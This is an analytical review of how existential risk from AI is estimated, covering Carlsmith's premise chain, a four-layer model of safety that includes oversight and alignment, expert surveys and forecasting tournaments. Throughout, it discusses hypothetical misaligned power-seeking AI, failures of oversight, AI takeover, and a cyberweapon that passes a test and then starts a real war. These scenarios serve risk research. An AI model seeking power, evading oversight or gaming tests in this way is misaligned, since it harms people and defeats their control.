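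Two reviewers each put the total risk from misaligned AI at about 2%, but for opposite reasons. One gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, but thought a trillion-dollar failure was 95% likely if the first three premises held. The other gave APS systems a 90% chance of becoming feasible and put the same failure at 10%. Their views imply very different risks from misuse, because the second reviewer thinks powerful systems are much more likely to exist.

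### Whether long chains understate the risk

Some critics think that multiplying many premises gives a misleadingly small product. Carlsmith's report lists three ways this could happen:

- People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.
- People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every added premise lowers the total.
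- The conclusion may be true even though one of the premises is false.

Multiplying probabilities compounds small errors. Someone who understates each of six probabilities by a tenth of its value will get a product about 53% of the correct one.

AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised the objection, usually called the multi-stage fallacy, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. Its premises are that APS systems become feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them about 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was somewhat too low, because he suspected that he had not allowed enough for the fallacy and because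 he saw additional risk in futures that don't quite satisfy all three premises.

Soares used the short version too, so the length of the chain cannot explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. He attributed the gap to substantive disagreements. He expects that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage mainly by thinking better than people do, for example by designing tiny machines that kill everyone at once. Carlsmith is less sure that such an advantage would come suddenly, or that one system would gain it while the rest of the world was also improving its AI.

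In reply to the general objection, Carlsmith wrote that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do require many conditions. The three-premise version was partly a test for bias, and it also gives about 5%. This is weak evidence, since Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep the versions consistent. They still aren't fully consistent. Every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version should give at least as high a probability, but before rounding it gives 4.6% and the longer one gives 5.1%.

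Carlsmith accepted the third problem, that a catastrophe can happen even if some premises are false, so he called the product a lower bound. One reviewer's answers show how much this and the other problems might matter. The reviewer, who also worried about the multi-stage fallacy, gave six estimates that multiply to about 44% but an overall probability of 65%. The difference shows that the reviewer didn't trust the chain to capture all the risk, but it doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

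Participants in a later workshop on the argument pointed out that the first three premises do not rule out safe APS systems, because a careful developer might have built one while a reckless competitor built a dangerous one. To estimate premise 4, a respondent therefore has to average over very different worlds. In some, safe systems are already defending people against dangerous ones. In others, early failures have prompted a strong response, or a dangerous system has appeared too suddenly for any response. Few people can do this averaging reliably in their heads, so the first problem on Carlsmith's list seems serious, though the size of the resulting error is unknown.

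### Estimating catastrophe or success

Another reviewer, whose figures multiplied to 30%, objected that asking about a chain leading to disaster encourages people to picture one AI system, or a few, going wrong. But lasting safety requires everyone able to release a dangerous system to refrain from doing so for as long as the danger lasts. If 20 developers each had an independent 2% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one would do so is 33%. The reviewer thought that respondents tend to underrate this problem, and that starting from the conditions for success would correct that tendency.

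Carlsmith answered that a question about achieving a very good future would be too broad, because it would have to cover people's misuse of aligned AI, futures that disappoint without a clear catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But Carlsmith agreed that preventing anyone from releasing such systems was important, and that the report could perhaps have stressed it more. The reviewer accepted that dangers unrelated to AI were out of scope, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe.

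A good future requires humanity to avoid misuse and conflict as well as a misalignment catastrophe. The two questions are therefore not logically equivalent, and their answers can differ for reasons other than the respondent's psychology. Carlsmith's answer shows that the 5% was not a total probability of AI catastrophe, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the probability of success.

The same reviewer also put the risk of any kind of existential catastrophe from AI at roughly 35% to 40%. The additional 5 to 10 percentage points cover everything outside the six premises, including misuse, hybrids and power-seeking that breaks one of the premises. They imply a 7% to 14% chance of catastrophe in the 70% of futures where at least one premise fails. Without a breakdown, readers cannot tell how much of this additional risk the reviewer attributed to misuse or conflict.

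### Simulating uncertainty about the premises

Researchers later rebuilt Carlsmith's chain as an interactive simulation. Users choose a central estimate for each premise, such as Carlsmith's or their own. The simulation puts a range around each estimate, and the researchers based the range's width on how much the reviewers disagreed. The simulation then draws one value for each premise, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible products.

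Multiplying Carlsmith's point estimates gives 5%. As the ranges around those estimates widen, the median product falls to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes because a few runs with high values for every premise balance the many runs with low products. The researchers argue that someone who needs a single probability to base a decision on should use the mean. They also point out that the effect on the median depends on how the argument is set up. If avoiding catastrophe required six things to go right, widening the ranges would raise the median risk.

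The simulation does not allow the premises to be correlated. It draws the six values independently, although its designers acknowledge that the estimates are probably related. For two uncertain estimates X and Y, the mean of the product is:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if high values of X tend to go with high values of Y. Suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If they are independent, the mean of their product is 25%. If they are always equal, it is 34%.

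Respondents who estimate a premise's probability "given premises 1 to 3" are meant to account for links between the events, but their errors can still be linked. For example, someone who underestimates how hard people will try to keep AI safe may overestimate the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5.

The reviewers' figures suggest that the omission matters. Nine of them estimated all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own six estimates first, and then averaging the products, gives 11.2%. The second figure is twice as high because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others. Two reviewers, with products of 30% and 44%, account for most of the difference, so the exact ratio means little. The difference also reflects a correlation between people's opinions,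 which need not match any correlation between the events. But the simulation uses the spread of opinion as its measure of uncertainty, and drawing a value for each premise independently discards the correlation between each reviewer's answers.

Carlsmith had tried a rougher simulation and noticed the same limitation. Adding correlations between premises would improve the misalignment estimate, and a race between states could plausibly make several premises more likely at once. But the estimate would still leave out misuse, and any war in which no AI system seeks power, because no premise covers either.

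### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They describe four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity.
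- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. "Destroyed" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. The results cover a few thousand years, so they can't be compared with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

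If each layer has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Correlated failures can make that chance much higher. Suppose half of all possible worlds are difficult, where each layer fails 80% of the time, and half are easy, where each fails 20% of the time. Each layer still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but all four fail in 41% of the difficult worlds and 0.16% of the easy ones, for an overall chance of 20.6%. If the layers always failed together, the chance would be 50%.

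Positive correlation between layer failures raises the risk here, because catastrophe requires every layer to fail. Positive correlation between separate routes to catastrophe lowers the chance that at least one of them occurs, if each route's overall probability is fixed.

Cappelen and colleagues use 6.25% as one of their examples. Each of their 50% figures is the chance that a layer fails if all the earlier ones have failed, so they do not assume independence. In the example of difficult and easy worlds, the correct conditional figures are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, which multiply to 20.6%. A reader who judged each layer separately and entered 50% four times would get 6.25%, less than a third of the true risk.

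They illustrate the range of possible results with five imaginary people. Each layer's percentage is the chance that it succeeds if the earlier layers have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
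| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

A sixth person gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of success, which implies a risk of up to 81%. Cappelen and colleagues put the lower end of the risk at about 24%, but multiplying four 75% chances of failure gives 32%.

They reject the strong optimist's view and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Their main argument is that low estimates require a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must also give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success to keep the risk below 5%. This calculation doesn't show that such confidence is mistaken, so the case against it rests on their arguments about each layer.

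Those arguments give reasons to expect the layers to fail together. Although Cappelen and colleagues introduce the challenges to the four layers as "structurally independent", they later say that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Both layers depend on fallible people and tools, and both would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. If AI systems have reasons to fight humanity over resources, they are also harder to control. Oversight should therefore be less likely to succeed once alignment has failed. None of the five examples includes a separate estimate of that difference, so readers have to estimate it themselves when they choose their own numbers.

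Rivalry between states could also link the layers. Cappelen and colleagues think a worldwide ban would be difficult partly because developers are racing and each wants the benefits of advanced AI. If that race prevents a ban, it may also leave less time to work on alignment and oversight.

The success of one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight may make a ban less likely by preventing the accidents that would persuade governments to impose one. Conditional estimates can include this effect if the person making them thinks of it.

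Cappelen and colleagues do not treat misuse consistently across the layers. They define the technical plateau broadly enough to rule out AI that could destroy humanity either by itself or in the hands of terrorists, but they define alignment and oversight in terms of the AI system's own goals. If both plateaus fail and terrorists obtain an obedient system, it is unclear whether alignment has succeeded, because the system does not have the goal of destroying humanity but would help people who do. A respondent who thinks only of rogue AI at that point will leave misuse out of the estimates for alignment and oversight.

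Cappelen and colleagues recognise part of this problem in a footnote. They say that if AI gave only slight help to an already powerful terrorist group, one could attribute the destruction to a cause other than AI. They suggest extending the model to such causes by estimating the total chance that humanity is destroyed and subtracting the part due to something other than AI. The subtraction requires a rule for attributing destruction that has both AI and other causes, and the estimated risk from AI depends on which rule the analyst chooses.

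## Expert surveys

A survey gathers probabilities from many people, so its result depends less on one analyst's choices than an estimate built from a chain of premises does. Some surveys collect a single total probability from each respondent, and others cover several scenarios or routes to catastrophe.

### The AI Impacts question and its variants

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. The 2022 survey covered two of those venues and had 738 participants. Both surveys are now old evidence of what researchers believe, but AI Impacts varied the wording of its main question, so readers can check whether the answers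 behave as total probabilities should.

AI Impacts asked each respondent one randomly assigned version of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the stated cause, and one had a time limit. The figures below come from the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
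|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "future AI advances" | None | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Human extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so someone with consistent beliefs should give the loss-of-control question a probability no higher than the AI-advances question. In both years, however, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was higher.

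The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the difference between the answers. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the AI-advances question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who saw the loss-of-control question. That small difference moved the median because it took the share past one half. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points. With these sample sizes and this spread of answers, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap in means was 4.8 points in the same direction, but the groups were small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

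Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. But because random assignment should give the groups similar beliefs, the difference in their answers probably came from the wording.

The AI-advances answers are hard to read as totals over all routes. A total should equal the risk from loss of control plus whatever misuse and conflict add. If loss of control has a probability of 19.4% and the other routes have an independent probability of 5%, the total is 23.4%, but the AI-advances answers averaged 16.2%.

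Naming a mechanism may make a catastrophe easier to imagine, a possibility psychologists have studied in other settings. Some respondents may also have read the loss-of-control question as asking what would happen *if* people could not control AI, and that conditional probability can be higher than the total without inconsistency. Others may have taken "inability to control" to include society's failure to stop people misusing AI. That reading would make the two questions more similar, but it wouldn't justify a higher answer to the loss-of-control question.

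AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey calls the loss-of-control question "a more specific version of the problem". It argues that researchers as a group put the risk from all versions of the problem at 5% or more, since every version had a median of at least 5%. This is reasonable as a lower bound, but by the same reasoning the 10% median for loss of control implies a total of at least 10%, whereas the researchers who gave a total directly had a median of 5%.

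Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean answer from 16.2% to 14.4%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%. Logic requires this direction, since a catastrophe within 100 years can't be more likely than one at any time, so respondents weren't simply answering at random.

In another part of the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario might be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so these ratings can't be converted into probabilities. None of the eleven scenarios they rated was a war.

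The question's format affected the answers even more than the cause it named. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming such AI would exist. The mean for "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, was 9% in 2023. This was about 7 points below the mean for the AI-advances question, even though assuming that very powerful AI exists should, if anything, raise the risk.

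It is also unclear what respondents were imagining. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts accepts that this simplification can mislead, particularly if people associate "extinction" and "disempowerment" with different causes. For example, respondents might associate extinction with an engineered pandemic and disempowerment with an AI takeover.

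Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole group, 5%. AI Impacts uses this to argue that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to take part. It is good evidence for that, but it also suggests that people can arrive at 5% without considering misalignment, misuse and conflict separately, let alone how they interact.

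### A total that covers more than AI

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

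The question does not mention AI. A natural pandemic would count, as would a nuclear war in which AI played no part, so the 25% is an upper limit on the median respondent's probability of AI causing such an outcome. Leaving out the cause has the advantage that the question needs no rule for attributing a catastrophe, even one with several causes.

Some comments suggest that respondents considered interactions. One respondent expected competition between companies and countries to produce a superintelligence that people could not control. Another thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and attributed most of its probability to later effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following civilisational collapse. But the published comments come from only a few people, and nobody reported how much of their probability depended on such chains of events.

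"Permanent human disempowerment" is harder to interpret. One respondent would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still strongly influenced it, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which in their view might not make the future bad.

The phrase is particularly ambiguous for misuse. If a small group used AI to establish a permanent dictatorship, most people would lose power but some humans would keep it. A respondent who gave 20% to an AI takeover and another 10% to such a dictatorship could answer either 20% or 30%. The respondents took this danger seriously, since 43 of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeovers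 by misaligned AI. The organisers did not ask for separate probabilities, so we can't tell from the survey whether these preferences reflect how large or how neglected each risk is.

The high figures partly reflect who attended the event. The organisers warned that people who choose to work on existential risk usually already believe it deserves attention. A critic added that the invitations favoured one set of views, and that widely read memos sent to attendees had promoted work on human takeovers. The organisers accepted that the event had a particular focus but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much.

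### Totals with a cause attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that included a panel of AI experts. The experts gave one probability for a catastrophe from any cause and another for a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of it.

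If AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. If they advance slowly, the median for AI falls to 2%. The institute also calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median ratio was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about what belongs in the AI share. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others saw the main non-AI paths as substantial risks in their own right. Two experts could therefore agree about the future but report different AI shares. If both put the total risk at 15%, including 4 percentage points for wars that AI helps to start, one might attribute 10 points to AI and the other 6, depending on whether they think AI directly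 causes those wars.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used a related design, but put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models instead of people and had each choose the most likely primary cause from four categories. Almost all chose loss of control over AI. But a respondent would make that choice whether it attributed 95% of the total risk to loss of control, or only 40%, with 20% for each of the other causes. The models also learned from human writing, so their agreement may mostly reflect which danger people have written about most.

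### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

An online survey from August 2020 started from the other end. Its designers contacted 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
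- **Influence-seeking AI:** developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and once those systems are capable enough, humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The definition excludes cases where either of the scenarios above "also occur".
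- **War:** a war between humans, which AI has made worse, causes the catastrophe. AI is "a significant risk factor", meaning that the catastrophe would not have happened without it, and the proximate cause is "the deliberate actions of humans".
- **Misuse:** one or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. The definition leaves out any catastrophe "caused by misuse in a war" if the war itself depended on developments in AI.
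- **Other scenarios.**

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". These medians don't have to add up to 100%, because a different person may be in the middle for each scenario. The means were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". When the designers added up each person's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%.

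Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers selected at random) to 6 (completely certain).

All these figures assume that a catastrophe occurs and give each scenario's share of the probability. To convert them into overall probabilities, a reader needs an estimate of the total risk from another source. If the total risk is 20%, a 10% share for war means a 2% probability that an AI-related war causes an existential catastrophe. If the scenarios don't overlap, their probabilities add up to the total. But they don't measure how much preventing one scenario would reduce the total risk, because another might follow in its place, or the same measure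 might prevent both.

### Where the 2020 survey would count a hybrid

The definitions determine what happens to hybrid catastrophes. Take the earlier example of an AI agent that shuts down part of a country's communications during a nuclear alert, so that leaders mistake the outage for an attack and launch their weapons. Suppose the war causes an existential catastrophe. A careful respondent could classify it as follows:

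1. **Is the catastrophe due to AI?** The designers included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Without the agent there would have been no outage and no war, so this one qualifies.
2. **Does a misalignment scenario fit?** The agent never becomes capable of dominating the world, and it is not one of several systems that learned to seek influence. It may have been pursuing an easy-to-measure goal, but humanity loses its influence because of nuclear weapons, so that scenario fits poorly too.
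3. **Does the war scenario fit?** AI made the crisis worse, the catastrophe would not have happened without it, and the proximate cause was a deliberate decision to launch. All the conditions hold.
4. **Does the misuse scenario fit?** Nobody intentionally used AI to cause harm, so it does not.

The whole catastrophe counts as war, so none of its probability is counted under misalignment, even though it required a misaligned system. Other mixed cases are counted differently.

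| Mixed case | Scenario that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned agent causes an outage that leads to nuclear war | War | The proximate cause is a deliberate launch by humans |
| A war prevents people from containing an AI system, which then takes over the world | Superintelligence | The proximate cause is the AI system's takeover |
| A state uses an AI-designed pathogen in a war that would have happened without AI | War and misuse | The misuse exclusion covers only wars that would not have happened without AI |
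| Terrorists use AI to fake an attack, and two states go to war | War and arguably misuse | The misuse comes before the war, so the exclusion may not apply |

The pathogen case fits both the war and misuse scenarios because their definitions apply the "without AI" test to different things. To count under the war scenario, a catastrophe must depend on AI, but the misuse scenario excludes it only if the war itself depended on AI. A war that starts for ordinary reasons and becomes catastrophic because of an AI-designed weapon therefore fits both.

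The designers acknowledged limitations, "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios", and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts. Respondents probably did not test each definition against awkward cases, so it is hard to know where they put hybrids. Some may have put them under "other", the option with the highest median. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind for that option, but most of those scenarios had no public write-up. The 20% for "other" may therefore include some hybrids, as well as dangers that don't involve interactions.

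The broad definition of a catastrophe due to AI also includes some catastrophes that AI did not help to cause. For example, it covers a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI system would have prevented, even if nobody has developed advanced AI by then. The designers said they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have realised this. Such a war would have to be classified as "other", because the war scenario requires AI to have helped cause the war.

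One result does suggest that respondents considered how the routes compete. Since starting work in the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario. The survey's designers suggested that some of these respondents might now expect another catastrophe to happen first. That would have lowered their overall probability of a superintelligence takeover, even if they still thought a takeover just as likely in a world without the other dangers.

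### Two overlapping causes

A survey from May 2021 asked about causes that were never meant to be exclusive. Its author sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 responded. They gave the probability that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been for each of two reasons:

- Humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research.
- AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

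The median was 20% for insufficient research (mean about 30%) and 30% for unintended behaviour (mean about 40%). The survey had no question about the probability that at least one of the two would happen.

That total must lie between the larger answer and the sum of the two. The table below shows these limits for the pair of medians and for four pairs of answers that respondents gave.

| Answers | Insufficient research | Unintended behaviour | Lowest total | Total if independent | Highest total |
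|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of medians | 20% | 30% | 30% | 44% | 50% |
| Respondent A | 10% | 12% | 12% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Respondent B | 20% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Respondent C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Respondent D | 20% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

The limits of 30% and 50% apply to a hypothetical respondent who gave both median answers. The median of all respondents' totals could be higher than 50%, because medians don't add up the way means do. The mean total must lie between about 40% and 70%.

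The true totals are probably near the lower limits. Insufficient research would mostly cause harm by leaving people with AI systems that don't do what they want, so a typical catastrophe would count under both headings. If that were the only way insufficient research could cause harm, the total would equal the answer for unintended behaviour. Independence is a poor assumption here, and it would raise the total for the pair of medians from 30% to 44%.

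A few respondents thought that insufficient research could cause harm in ways other than unintended behaviour. One gave it a higher probability than unintended behaviour, reasoning that a massive research effort might also prevent failures of coordination, including nuclear war. This person's answer about research therefore included some of the risk from conflict. Another gave 73% for insufficient research and 70% for unintended behaviour, citing existential risks from AI other than misalignment that had technical solutions.

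Conflict also came up in the answers about unintended behaviour. One respondent gave a 26% probability of catastrophe from insufficient research and 66% from unintended behaviour, and explained the gap partly by competition. Alignment might always make AI less capable, which would give rivals a reason to do without it, so the catastrophe could happen even if the research succeeded.

One respondent pointed out that misaligned AI could sometimes protect the world from misuse. When the people deploying a system have bad intentions, the future could be better if the system does not carry them out. This respondent gave 56% when reading the question as about AI doing systematic harm, but 38% when reading it literally. Few published surveys include a respondent whose estimate changed because of an interaction between misuse and misalignment.

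Even a combined total would not cover every AI catastrophe. If a dictator used an obedient AI system to take permanent control, the case would count only if more technical research could have prevented it, because the system would have done what its user wanted. The total could also include outcomes that most people would not call catastrophic, because a wonderful future may still be much less valuable than the best one possible. One respondent was unsure whether to count such futures and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise.

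### Separate probabilities for 24 risks

The most detailed recent survey to separate misuse from misalignment is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 and asked them to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would have catastrophic results within five years.

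The threshold was far below extinction. It could be met by more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or a comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. Assuming governments and organisations carried on as usual, the mean probability was 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, about 17% for misalignment, and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

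These three figures roughly correspond to misuse, misalignment and part of the conflict route. They come from different groups, because experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. If the figures instead all described one person's beliefs, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be between 21% and 55%, or 45% if the risks were independent.

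The categories probably overlap a lot. If a race leads a company to release a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, the event fits both competitive dynamics and misalignment. War has no category of its own. A war involving autonomous weapons would fit under weapons and cyberattacks, but a nuclear war that followed an AI failure doesn't clearly fit anywhere. At least one expert on the panel seems to have had such cases in mind, warning that AI failures in national security "could trigger cascading geopolitical consequences".

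Another category, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and unintended failures. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly count both here and under weapons and cyberattacks. Yet the mean for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, barely above the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. A category that includes most AI-enabled attacks and also many misalignment catastrophes should have a noticeably higher probability, unless nearly all of them would happen in the same futures. The experts may have believed that, or they may have rated the broad category as if it were no broader than the others, as the AI Impacts respondents seem to have done with "future AI advances". We can't tell which from these figures, because the groups rating the two categories differed and both estimates have wide margins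 of error.

Across the full list, 18 risks had a mean probability of at least 10%, so their sum is at least 180%. If the risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts considered a catastrophe that likely, because the experts were not asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

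The experts also estimated each risk on the assumption that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Every estimate fell. Weapons and cyberattacks dropped to 12%, misalignment to 9% and competitive dynamics to 7%, which puts the chance of at least one of these catastrophes between 12% and 28%. The efforts would almost certainly lower that total too, but the separate figures don't prove it, because the total would rise from 21% to 28% if the three catastrophes overlapped as much as possible without the efforts and not at all with them.

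## Forecasting tournaments and platforms

A forecasting tournament has written rules for deciding whether each forecast was right. If a question names a cause, the rules must specify what counts as causing a catastrophe, so a reader can often work out how to classify a catastrophe with several causes. Most surveys leave more of that judgment to the respondent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

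The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and 80 experts in various fields. Over four stages, they made forecasts, shared them in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. Each team also summarized its main arguments. The question materials included earlier estimates, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's, so the forecasts were not fully independent of them.

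Nobody could score forecasts about 2100 during the tournament, so for years after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores. A participant who noticed a dangerous interaction that everyone else had missed could not raise their score by including it in their own forecast. They could only try to persuade others or win one of the prizes for good written reasoning.

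The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Neither definition covers a dictatorship or an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. Hadshar, in a review of the AI questions written with the institute, gives these medians:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
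| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants made their last changes to these percentages in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views despite months of argument. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about its long-range risks.

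Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are more accurate, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who Hadshar notes are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

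### Where a war started by AI would count

The tournament's rules attribute an extinction to AI if AI is the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that "proximate" includes any event that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the preceding year. The nuclear questions applied the same test to nuclear weapons and also counted deaths from a nuclear winter.

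In the earlier example, an AI agent shuts down a country's communications during a nuclear alert, leading a government to launch its weapons by mistake. AI passes the test because there would have been no launch without the agent, which acted well within the year. Nuclear weapons also pass, because without them the mistake would not have killed so many people. The institute intended the nuclear questions to cover a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm, such as the one Petrov faced in 1983. If enough people died, this war would count in full under both AI and nuclear weapons, but only once in an overall total.

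A pandemic could also count twice. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen and released it within months, the deaths would count under AI and normally also under a question about engineered pathogens. If they stored the pathogen for three years before releasing it, AI's part might have come too early to count. The one-year limit also excludes much of the slow damage in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. The collapse in the 2040 scenario would still count if it killed enough people, because an AI-driven cyberattack triggers it.

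Preventive war is harder to classify. Suppose a state bombs a rival's data centres to stop it from building AGI, and the conflict escalates to nuclear war. The war would not have happened without AI, but AI was only the target. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether AI's role counts as "substantial involvement".

The tournament's AI figure is therefore close to a single total for misalignment, misuse and conflict. It includes most hybrid catastrophes involving AI, but it can't be broken down by route.

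The team summaries show that some participants considered interactions. One team listed the use of narrower AI systems in already dangerous areas, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens. A participant on another team expected armed forces to adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, making nuclear war more likely over time. A third team imagined a military cyberweapon that learns to seize control systems, passes a test that requires it to start a nuclear war, and then starts a real one to prove itself. That would be a hybrid catastrophe because it requires both a reckless military programme and a system that pursues its own aim.

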